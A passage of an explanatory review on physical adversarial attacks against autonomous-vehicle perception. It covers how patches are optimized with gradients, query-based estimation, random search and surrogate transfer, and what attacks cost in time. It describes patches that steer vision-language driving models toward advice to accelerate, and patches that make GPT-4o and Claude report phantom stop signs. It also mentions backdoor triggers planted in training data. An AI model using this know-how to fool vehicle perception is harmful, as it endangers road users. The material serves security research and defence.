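# Attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, and the time and cost of making them

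## How an autonomous vehicle perceives the road and where an attacker can interfere

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software steers and brakes using sensor data, mainly camera images but in many designs also laser and radar measurements. Perception is the part of the system that turns this data into a description of the road, its signs and other road users. Because perception relies on neural networks trained on examples, a person outside the car can make it fail with an object or a light that the sensors register normally. An adversarial pattern is an input designed to make a perception model give a wrong output. A patch is an adversarial pattern confined to one area of the scene, such as a printed sticker or a screen.

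### From a stop sign to the brake

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at constant speed. A forward camera takes perhaps twenty images a second, and the sign grows from one image to the next. If one treats the lens as a single point, similar triangles give

s / f = L / D

where L is the real size of the sign, D its distance, f the focal length and s the size of the sign in the image. Halving the distance doubles the size. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, derive from this that the number of frames showing the sign at a given size falls with the square of that size. For most of the approach, then, the sign is small.

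Each image goes to an object detector, a neural network that returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The same network often both finds a sign (detection) and names it (classification), though some systems pass the box to a separate sign classifier. A detector can miss a sign even when no one has tampered with it. Wang and colleagues filmed a printed stop sign beside a real road, from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the video through several research models. YOLO v2, an older and fast detector, found the unaltered sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond that. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design that is usually slower and more accurate, found it in every frame out to 45 metres.

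A driving system uses a tracker to link detections over time rather than acting on single frames. The tracker creates a record of an object after H consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after R consecutive frames without one. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, 3 and 5 for the open-source Autoware.AI, and 4 and 40 for a tracker from the research literature. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, a car moves about 0.67 metres between frames, so six missed frames correspond to 4 metres of road and forty to about 27. An attacker who wants to erase a sign the tracker has already recorded must prevent its detection over that whole distance.

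The planner uses the tracked sign to compute a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller converts the profile into braking. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and about 20 metres from 35. To stop at the line, the car must detect the sign before it is this close. Missing the sign in earlier frames does no harm if the car still detects it in time.

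The level at which success is counted therefore matters. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack gets its intended output. For one altered sign, Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2 at image level, averaged over all distances. By the same average, the detector missed the clean sign about 66% of the time, including in every frame beyond 20 metres. In simulations that fed the measured detection rates into tracking, planning and control, neither this sign nor any other published design they tested made the car cross the stop line.

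### What LiDAR, radar and maps add

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser pulses and uses the reflections to build a cloud of points, each with three coordinates. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It captures less detail, but it measures speed directly and works in fog and rain. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, the company's vehicles use LiDAR for geometry, radar for velocity, and cameras for reading street signs and the colour of traffic lights.

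The extra sensors protect the detection of large objects better than the reading of signs. If a pattern hides a parked truck from the camera, LiDAR still returns points from its large solid body. If a pattern hides the word on a stop sign, LiDAR can confirm only that a plate stands on a post. A map may supply the missing information. Waymo treats its high-definition maps as one more input and reserves real-time computation for what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. This implies that the map still records a permanent sign after someone puts a sticker on it, but has no record of a temporary one.

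Engineers combine sensor data in two main ways, early fusion and late fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in their survey *SoK*, define early fusion as joining raw or lightly processed data. The software uses the known positions of the sensors to project LiDAR points onto the camera image, and one network learns from both. In late fusion, the system detects objects separately from each sensor's data and then matches the detections, for example by accepting a pair if the LiDAR box, projected into the image, overlaps the camera box by more than a set threshold. Early fusion requires precise calibration and a lot of computing power. Late fusion is more modular, but an attacker can try to deceive each sensor separately. In both cases, the rule for reconciling the sensors is part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can feed input to the system.

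Tesla uses only cameras, but Waymo holds that cameras alone cannot support driverless service. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a head start, and that the dispute is unresolved.

### Who is driving, and how the software divides the work

The engineering association SAE sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *SoK*, an earlier survey of this field by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), describes a Level 2 system as one that controls both steering and speed while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no driver but works only within set limits, such as a mapped city. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is driver assistance, while Waymo's taxis are driverless. If an attack makes a driver-assistance system miss a stop sign, the driver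 may still notice and brake. In a driverless taxi, the vehicle itself has to correct the mistake.

The chain from sign to brake above describes a modular system, in which detection, prediction and planning are separate components with interfaces that engineers define. Errors made early travel down the chain. End-to-end models replace the chain with one network that learns to map sensor data directly to a path or to control commands. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, call these vision-action models and set beside them a newer family that adds language. In their notation a vision-language-action model computes

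a = H(F(x))

where x contains camera images, other sensor data, written instructions and the state of the vehicle, F is a large model trained on images and text, and H turns its internal representation into an action, such as a steering angle or a row of waypoints. Some designs let this model drive directly. Others confine it to slow deliberation and leave the execution to a faster planner.

End-to-end designs are no longer used only for demonstration, as Shen and colleagues described them in 2022. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the model in Waymo's commercial fleet also learns end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language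 model interprets rare scenes (such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane), and a decoder turns both into predictions and a planned path. Waymo's system differs from the others in that it still produces explicit objects along the way, and a separate layer checks every path before the car follows it.

How an attack shows up depends on the vehicle's architecture. In a modular system, a hidden stop sign shows up as a missing bounding box. A pure end-to-end model may have no such box, so the error appears only as a path that does not slow down. A separate check helps to the extent that it uses separate evidence, and Waymo's description leaves some doubt about this because the decoder that generates the path also supplies signals for validating it. A check against physical limits would catch an impossible swerve, but it might pass a smooth path through a junction where the shared perception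 had missed the stop sign.

### Accident, attack and intrusion

Perception can also fail without an attack. In March 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, widened an investigation that covers an estimated 2.4 million Teslas (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which glare or something in the air, such as dust, reduced visibility. In the crashes under review, the camera-based system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) noted that the drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions. The case contains no evidence of an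 attack, but it shows that perception errors in vehicles already in service can end in crashes, and that a supervising driver does not always prevent them.

Low sun or a worn sign causes errors by chance, while an attacker looks for an input that causes the error, chooses the junction and can repeat the trial until it works. Millions of miles without a certain failure are therefore evidence that it is rare in ordinary traffic, but they provide little evidence of how hard it is to cause deliberately.

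In an intrusion, the attacker gets into the vehicle's computers or network and installs malicious code or alters the messages between components. A perception attack needs no such access. The software runs as its makers wrote it, on genuine readings from the vehicle's own sensors, so authenticating messages does not stop the attack. Shen and colleagues' survey separates physical-layer from cyber-layer attacks along these lines and finds only six of the cyber-layer kind. It divides physical-layer attacks into changes to the surroundings (stickers, objects, projections) and signals aimed at a sensor.

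In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that a harmless-looking object, such as a traffic cone or a roadside billboard, later triggers an error. Although the trigger is on the road, the attack requires access to the model's development. Adversarial patterns in the strict sense act on a finished model while it processes new data, the stage at which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) places them.

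### What an attacker may want, and what he needs to know

A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object or sign, which can lead to a collision or a missed stop. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object or sign that is not there, so the car may brake unnecessarily. The attacker can also leave the detection in place and change its label. Khan and colleagues call this a targeted attack if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, and a non-targeted attack if any wrong label will do. Other attacks shift positions by displacing the box that the tracker follows, distorting the estimated distance to the car ahead, or bending the detected lane so that the vehicle drifts out of the real one.

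The attacker may also just want the car to stop and stay stopped. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that simulate a fixed obstacle or a permanent red light, which strand the vehicle and may block the traffic behind it. These attacks are hard to defend against because a car should stop for an obstacle. Tuning the system to stop whenever its perception is uncertain makes it safer against attacks that hide objects, but also makes it easier to strand.

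The knowledge an attacker needs also varies widely. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. A black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals. The attacker can repeatedly send inputs to the target, each called a query, and keep the changes that bring the output closer to the goal. Alternatively, the attacker can compute a pattern on a surrogate model, whose internals they can inspect, and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works against the target. Shen and colleagues define black-box more narrowly and classify attacks that use the model's confidence scores as gray-box. By their count, two thirds of the published attacks were white-box. Manufacturers do not normally publish the weights of the models in their cars, so a white-box attack on a vehicle in service would require inside knowledge unless the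 pattern transfers from another model.

### Origins and state of the research

The idea came from work on digital images, where researchers found that they could alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person would notice nothing but a neural network would assign it to the wrong class. It was uncertain at first whether this would work on a road, where distance and light change. Lu and colleagues, whose 2017 paper is the oldest in the survey by Shen and colleagues, concluded that there was "no need to worry" about such examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. In the same year, other researchers misled sign-recognition models with stickers on a stop sign, and in 2018 two papers demonstrated physical attacks on detectors, which have to find the sign in a full scene.

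The most recent count is the April 2026 survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan, who selected 48 peer-reviewed studies from 124 candidate papers and distinguished 20 attack methods in them. The studies were published from 2019 to 2025. Of the 48, 17 cover cameras, 17 LiDAR, 7 radar and 7 systems that fuse several sensors. In several of the fusion studies, the attacker manipulates only one sensor. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker alters the input to the sensors, and attacks on later stages are much rarer. Black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while most work on LiDAR and radar assumes white-box knowledge.

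Only 15 studies include any real-world testing, and even fewer vary the weather or light. The rest rely on recorded datasets and simulation. Khan and colleagues say this is because closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars are expensive, and academic groups seldom have access to the fusion software of commercial vehicles. Four years earlier, Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the work they reviewed measured how attacks affected the whole system's driving. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%.

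Khan and colleagues also object that papers often recommend sensor fusion as a remedy without testing whether it stops the attack they present. To support this, they ran a small experiment in which they added a pedestrian to a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The perception model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They used no laser or projector, and claim only that fusion would fail if someone could produce such signals. Even this claim may be too strong, because their background section describes the model they used, PointPillars, as a LiDAR detector, so it is unclear how much the forged camera image contributed.

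## How a disruptive pattern is computed

Computing an adversarial pattern is much like training a neural network. Training software adjusts the network's weights until its outputs for a fixed set of images are right, whereas the attacker's software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts part of the image until the output is wrong. The attacker first decides which pixels may change and how to express the distance from the intended error as a single number, called the loss. The software then searches for pixel values that reduce the loss.

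### The patch and the loss

A patch replaces one part of the image and leaves the rest alone. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, write this, in slightly different letters, as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original camera image, represented as a list of brightness values, and x' is the altered image that reaches the model. The patch content is δ. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, so it sets the patch's shape and position. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The altered image therefore equals δ inside the patch and x everywhere else. Most attacks fix m beforehand and search only for δ. Guo and colleagues search for both, starting from a region of the scene identified by a language model as a place where someone could plausibly put up a patch.

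The loss depends on the attacker's goal. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for each of three goals. In these formulas, f_i(x') is the model's confidence in class i, s is the true class, t is the class the attacker wants, and τ is the confidence below which a detector discards a box.

| Attack | Loss L | L is negative when |
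|---|---|---|
| Hiding | max f_i(x') − τ | no class reaches the threshold |
| Untargeted | f_s(x') − max f_i(x') over i ≠ s | some wrong class beats the true one |
| Targeted | max f_i(x') over i ≠ t − f_t(x') | the wanted class beats all others |

Suppose a model assigns a stop sign confidences of 0.70 for "stop", 0.20 for "speed limit" and 0.10 for "give way". The untargeted loss and the targeted loss for "speed limit" are both 0.50. A pattern then changes the confidences to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The untargeted loss falls to −0.05 because "give way" now has the highest confidence, but the targeted loss is still 0.15. In a detector with a threshold of 0.5, the same values would make a hiding attack succeed, because all three are below the threshold. An appearing attack can reverse the hiding loss to τ − f_t(x'), which falls as the detector's confidence in a nonexistent object rises.

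The hiding formula assumes a single box, but detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for one sign. The attacker has to push every one below the threshold.

An attacker targeting an end-to-end model can define the loss on the driving commands. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss 1 − b to stop a simulated car, where b is the braking command between 0 and 1. If the model outputs waypoints instead, the loss is the sum of their squared distances from the car, which is smallest when all the waypoints are at the car's current position. The loss for steering the car penalizes the difference from a chosen speed and steering angle. Even when the loss is low and the model's output is wrong, other modules in the car can still overrule it.

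Attacking a model that answers in words requires a different loss. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) choose a sentence they want the model to produce, such as advice to accelerate because the road is clear. A text encoder converts this sentence and the model's actual answer into vectors. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 0 when the vectors point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

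### The gradient step

With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, written ∇L. It has one entry for every pixel value and shows how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves in training, delivers all the entries in one backward pass through the network. The attacker then updates the patch:

δ ← δ − α · sign(m ⊙ ∇L)

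The step size is α, and sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, up or down. The mask sets the gradient to zero outside the patch. After each step, the software clips any value that a printer or screen cannot produce, then computes a new gradient.

A model with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white, and let the model compute

score = w · x + b

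with weights w = (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 0.4) and b = −0.3. A positive score means "stop sign". For the image x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.30 − 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.19, and the model reports a stop sign.

To hide the sign, the attacker can use the score itself as the loss, and its gradient is w. Moving each pixel by 0.1, down if its weight is positive and up if it is negative, gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4). The score falls by 0.2, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ends at −0.01. Each change is small, but they all lower the score. Of the sixteen ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.1, this is the only one that takes the score below zero, so random noise of the same strength would nearly always leave the sign recognized.

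The effect grows with the number of pixels in the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the change in the score as ε · m · n, where ε is the change per pixel, n is the number of pixels and m here is the average size of a weight (not the mask). In the example this is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2. With 400 pixels and the same average weight, a change of 0.001 per pixel would produce the same change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, gave a photograph by shifting the pixels by about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can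 store.

A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. If the attacker sets only the first pixel of the original image to 0, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the score drops by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, to −0.11. Gradient steps of 0.1 would take the pixel from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with scores of 0.14, 0.09, 0.04 and −0.01, so four steps are enough to make the score negative. The choice of pixel also matters, because blackening the second pixel, whose weight is negative, would raise the score to 0.35.

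Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough around a given image for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, each with its own linear formula. The four-pixel model therefore explains how small changes add up, but does not fully explain why networks fail. The changes in formula also explain why attackers usually take many short steps, since the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour further away.

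A patch is more practical on a road than a faint change to the whole image, because nobody standing beside the road can alter the sky and the other cars too. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. When they put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from labelling the scene "banana" with 97% confidence to labelling it "toaster" with 99%. A photograph of a real toaster inserted into test images worked much less well than the patch, so the patch's effect did not come only from looking like a toaster. They think the patch works because image classifiers learn to give one label per picture, and so to pick out its most conspicuous object. This explanation fits detectors less well, because they look for many objects at once. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to find the "toaster"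 and still process the rest of the scene normally.

### The objection of 2017 and the reply

So far the attacker has fed the finished image directly to the model. On a road, the pattern reaches the model through a camera on a moving car. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that physical patterns fail as distance and angle change. A pattern might fool the model in one frame, but in the next it appears larger, from a slightly different angle and in different light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that such results led some researchers to dismiss physical attacks as infeasible.

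The four-pixel model shows why the objection was reasonable. If the faintly altered image becomes 10% brighter, its score rises from −0.01 to about 0.02 and the model detects the stop sign again, because the faint change had pushed the score only just past the threshold. With the black patch, the score is still −0.09 at 10% more brightness. The patch is vulnerable, however, to slipping onto the neighbouring pixel.

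Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. Patterns failed under new conditions, they argued, because the attacker had optimized them for a single image. Their method, expectation over transformation, makes the changing conditions part of the calculation. In the notation used here, the attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

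E over t from T of L(t(x')) ≈ (1/K) · [L(t₁(x')) + … + L(t_K(x'))]

Each t is a transformation such as a rotation, a change of distance, darker light or blur. T is the probability distribution of the transformations that the attacker considers, and E is the average over T. Since nobody can compute this average exactly, the software draws K random transformations at every step, computes the loss for each and follows the gradient of the mean loss. Brown and colleagues also average over background pictures and patch positions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

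Suppose the one-pixel patch lands on the first pixel in half of all frames and on the second in the other half. A black patch then gives scores of −0.11 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.12. A white patch gives 0.39 and −0.45, with a mean of −0.03. White is therefore the better choice on average, although the single-image calculation would have rejected it. But the white patch fails in every frame where it lands on the first pixel. A good average can hide such failures, which matter when a tracker needs only a few consecutive detections to register a sign.

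Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an ordinary image classifier. They computed a colour pattern for a toy turtle, printed the turtle in 3D and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, the class they had picked at random, in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and recognized a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball with a pattern computed for "espresso" as an espresso in 59%. It labelled copies without the pattern correctly every time. These results disprove the general claim that physical patterns stop working when the view changes.

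The turtle experiment leaves open whether the method works on a sign seen from an approaching car. It tested a classifier rather than a detector, and the calculation covered a narrow range of distances, from 2.5 to 3.0 in the rendering software's units, a difference of a fifth. In the road test by Wang and colleagues, the sign was filmed from 45 metres down to 4, so it grew more than elevenfold in the image. Long range remains difficult because the sign appears small, and averaging cannot restore detail that the camera did not capture.

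With K transformations, each step of the method takes K passes through the model instead of one. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. Rendering new views took so much computation that they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

A pattern is not guaranteed to work under conditions outside T. A wider T generally requires a stronger and therefore more visible change, and if T is too wide, no pattern works at all. Zimmer and colleagues include viewing angle, apparent size, slight rotation, brightness, background, misalignment and motion blur, but warn that overly complex transformations keep the search from converging. Fernandez and colleagues use small shifts and mild changes in brightness and contrast, which cover only slight deviations from the views they started with.

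An attacker who has chosen a location can limit the computation to the views that occur there. Wong and colleagues drove their target agent through a simulated location several times and recorded what its camera saw. They then used the camera's position to work out how a patch at a fixed spot would appear in each image, and adjusted the patch's colours for the light and its sharpness for the camera's resolution. The drawback is that the pattern depends on the chosen place and approach.

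Printing also introduces errors. Wong and colleagues add terms to the loss that penalize unprintable colours and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, since fine detail disappears in print or in the camera. Athalye and colleagues found that even good 3D printers reproduced colours poorly, and that the errors varied from one print to another. They treated these errors as another random transformation.

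### Estimating the gradient from queries

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights cannot use backpropagation, but can still measure the gradient if they can see the model's scores. In the four-pixel model, raising the first pixel by 0.1 gives a score of 0.24, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.14. The difference divided by the total change of 0.2 is 0.5, which is exactly the hidden weight. At two queries per pixel, the attacker can find all four weights with eight queries.

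For a real image this is too slow to be practical. A patch of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 786,432 values, so a single gradient would take more than 1.5 million queries. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that an early pixel-by-pixel method had a high success rate, but that its main drawback was the number of queries it needed.

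*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced a cheaper estimate, based on a technique known as natural evolution strategies. Instead of testing pixels one at a time, the software changes all of them at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. In the form that *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives, applied here to a patch, the estimate is

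g = 1/(2σn) · Σ [L(δ + σu_i) − L(δ − σu_i)] · u_i

where u_1 to u_n are the random directions and σ is the size of the trial change. A direction that alters the loss strongly gets a large weight in the sum, and one that makes no difference drops out. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient.

Fernandez and colleagues applied this method to vision-language models inside the driving simulator CARLA. They tried 20 directions per step, each with two evaluations, over 150 steps:

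20 × 2 × 150 = 6,000 queries per patch

The count of 6,000 queries may be too low because it doesn't account for the five randomly transformed versions of each candidate patch over which they averaged the loss. If each version took its own query, the total would be 30,000. Either way, the gradient estimate is rough, since 150 steps of 20 directions explore at most 3,000 directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

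### Random search

An attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradient. The software starts with an arbitrary pattern, changes part of it at random and queries the model. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries another. On the four-pixel image, the software might first blacken the second pixel, which raises the score to 0.35, and undo the change. It might then blacken the first, which lowers the score to −0.11, and stop.

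Random search suits discrete choices, such as where to place a patch on an image. A gradient can show that a pixel should be slightly darker, but a patch can only move by whole pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search to choose both the location and the content of a patch. It needed fewer queries than the other black-box methods in its comparison, including one that used estimated gradients.

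Zimmer and colleagues build their pattern from small squares that are either present or absent. Their software replaces many squares at first, when large improvements are still likely, and only a few later. In a digital test on German traffic signs, the search changed the classifier's label for 90.6% of the images, with an average of 123 queries. A single random arrangement changed the label for 45.4%. Three more elaborate search methods, including a genetic algorithm, reached 86.4% to 88.8% with 150 to 162 queries, so the simple rule has a modest advantage.

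The attacks behind the figures of 123 and 6,000 queries had different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which method is more efficient. The smaller figure comes from attacks on a small sign classifier. Each used a pattern with few possible positions on a single fixed image, and any wrong label counted as success. Fernandez and colleagues used a patch of several hundred thousand values to steer a large model towards a specific sentence. Making a pattern robust to changes in distance and light also multiplies the evaluations needed, whether the method is random search or gradients.

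### Transfer from surrogates

The remaining route is transfer, for which the attacker runs the white-box method on one or more surrogate models instead of the target.

Transfer is possible because different networks share some of their errors. Goodfellow and colleagues report that models with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same altered image. Transferred patterns are less effective than patterns computed directly on the target. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of images when the patterns were computed on the network itself, and 40.9% when they were computed on a second network trained in a different way.

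Computing a pattern on several surrogates at once makes it more likely to fool the target model, because a pattern that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four image classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The patch could fool the fifth model, but doing so reliably required a far larger patch than attacking one known model on one known image. They also saw some transfer to a commercial recognition app on a phone, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

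Guo and colleagues adapted the approach to large models that answer in words. They describe the scene they want the model to report, have an image generator draw it, and adjust the patch until several surrogate image encoders give the patched photograph and the drawing similar internal representations. While adjusting the patch, they crop the photograph at random but always keep the patch in view, because a crop without it has a mask of zero everywhere and therefore a gradient of zero.

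The main test measured how often the attack could make general-purpose models report a stop sign in 992 road photographs that had none. It succeeded on 40.3% of the images with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier patch methods, designed for simpler vision tasks, stayed below 2% on all three models. The attack therefore transfers to black-box models, but unevenly, and the test used models reading single photographs rather than systems driving a car.

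If no suitable surrogate exists, the attacker can train one. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* describes a procedure in which the attacker sends images to the target, records its labels and trains a new model to imitate them. This again requires queries, but the attacker needs only the target's labels, not its scores.

### What access a car in service provides

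A white-box attack requires the attacker to obtain the model's weights. Wong and colleagues assume this is possible because a car might run an openly published model, which the attacker could download. As far as they know, no deployed vehicle uses any of the driving agents they attacked. If a manufacturer keeps the weights secret, Zimmer and colleagues think an attacker may not be able to extract the model from the car.

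Gradient estimation and random search need a numerical output for thousands, or at least dozens, of chosen inputs. A car normally offers no way to submit an image and read the confidence. Fernandez and colleagues call such access realistic because production systems hide their internals and expose only the results of queries, but that describes an online service better than a car. Zimmer and colleagues suggest using a debug interface, which would require more access than a passer-by has, even if the finished pattern later works from the roadside.

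Zimmer and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the attacker could be a user of the car and watch on the dashboard how it reads a manipulated sign. But the dashboard shows at most a label, which provides little information for a search. In the four-pixel model, the scores 0.24 and 0.14 both appear as "stop sign", so the attacker cannot see the difference between them and the estimated gradient is zero. Random search has the same problem, because the attacker cannot detect an improvement that doesn't change the label.

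Of these routes, only transfer from an independently trained surrogate lets the attacker compute the pattern without access to the target. The attacker can compute several candidates and test them on a car of the same model if it is on sale. If the target is a robotaxi whose operator keeps the whole fleet, the attacker would have to test them in traffic, and could observe whether the car stops but not how close a failed pattern came to working.

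## How long a pattern takes to make and what it costs

The search for a pattern on a graphics processor takes up only part of the time needed to prepare an attack. The attacker also needs a model to compute on, either the target itself or a surrogate, and images of the place where the pattern will appear. Once the software has found a pattern, the attacker prints or builds it and tests it in front of a camera. If the test fails, the search starts again. Finally, someone has to put the pattern in place. As a sum, this is

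T = M + I + n · (C + P + O) + D

where M is the time to obtain or train a model, I the time to collect images, C the computing time, P the production time, O the time for testing outdoors and D the time to place the finished pattern. The brackets enclose the work that a failed test makes the attacker repeat, and n is the number of rounds. Everything before D belongs to crafting time. D is worth keeping apart because the attacker spends it at the roadside, where people may notice.

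Most published times are values of C. Researchers often describe the other stages in detail but seldom add how long they took.

### Stages with and without a published time

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, went through nearly all of these stages on a small model car, the Quanser QCar. They calibrated its front camera, photographed backgrounds with it, pasted signs from a public German collection into the photographs and trained two detectors on the resulting images. They ran the smaller detector on the car and used the larger one to compute the patches. They produced the patches with an image generator, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, so that the patches would look less like noise. They then printed the patches and fixed them to a stop sign.

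Of all this work, they give a duration only for the recordings. They tested five types of patch in three sizes, at three positions on the sign and from five distances, and ran the detector for 15 seconds each time while the car and the sign stood still:

5 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 15 s = 3,375 s ≈ 56 minutes

If moving the sign and changing the patch took two minutes per combination, that would add seven and a half hours. An attacker doesn't need such a complete comparison and could record one patch in one position from five distances in 75 seconds. But D'Urso and colleagues had trained the target themselves. An outsider would have to use a surrogate and would probably need more rounds.

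Two of the five patch types were a plain white and a plain black square, for which C is zero. At a distance of 0.30 metres, the largest computed patches lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign by 0.32 to 0.36, from an original 0.78, and plain squares of the same size lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27. At 0.60 metres, the large black square had more effect than any of the three computed patches. Computing the pattern helped most clearly with the smallest patches at the shortest distance, where the plain squares had almost no effect. These losses of confidence were measured on a model car and do not necessarily mean that a sign would be missed. D'Urso and colleagues are right to insist on the comparison with plain squares, because otherwise a researcher could attribute to the computation an effect that comes from covering part of the sign.

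Building a device for an attack can take more work than the computation. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, attacked sign classifiers with a rotating display that emits near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras register. As far as they know, nobody sells such a display, so they built several in different sizes. To avoid trying out positions on the sign by hand, they ran a simulation using one photograph of the sign and ten of the running display. The software laid the display over the sign at every point of a grid, varied the brightness, scale and perspective at random, and counted how often a classifier gave a wrong label. They then ran the physical test with the display at the grid point that had produced the most errors.

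The simulation predicted a good position for the stop sign but not which wrong labels it would get in the physical test. Kühr and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sign's red, which looked different in the physical test because of reflections and the camera's colour correction. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker who accepts any wrong label, but one who wants a particular label would have to repeat the computation, which raises n.

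The stop-sign test used 30 seconds of video for each of two light patterns at each of four distances, four minutes in total. The daytime tests took place indoors, and the display works only in dim light, because in daylight the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole pattern. An attacker would have to wait for dusk before each outdoor test.

Zimmer and colleagues give a time of a few tens of seconds for deploying their near-infrared pattern, but this covers only D, the last stage. Before that, they measured how infrared light changes a sign's colours in the camera image, at brightness levels from 100 to 6,000 lux. They have published their code and a set of infrared sign photographs, so a later attacker could skip some of that preparation.

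### PhysPatch and eight other methods

Guo and colleagues compared the computing times of nine methods on the same hardware. Their own method, PhysPatch, is designed to make a model report a stop sign that isn't there. Its steps show which work the published time includes.

First, segmentation software marks the objects in a road photograph, and GPT-4o chooses the region for the patch. At the centre (x₀, y₀) of this region, the attack software sets up a bell-shaped field

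Φ = exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the bell. The patch covers every pixel at which Φ reaches a threshold. At each step, the software raises the field wherever the gradient indicates that more patch would help, and also raises the threshold. The patch therefore shrinks and changes shape until its area is no larger than 120 by 120 pixels, which is 1% of a photograph of 1,600 by 900.

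The software adjusts the content of the patch over 300 steps. As surrogates it uses three variants of CLIP, a published model that relates images to captions. For each surrogate, it compares the patched photograph with a drawing of the wanted scene:

L = Σ [1 − cos(g, g*)] + η · Σ [1 − cos(f, f*)]

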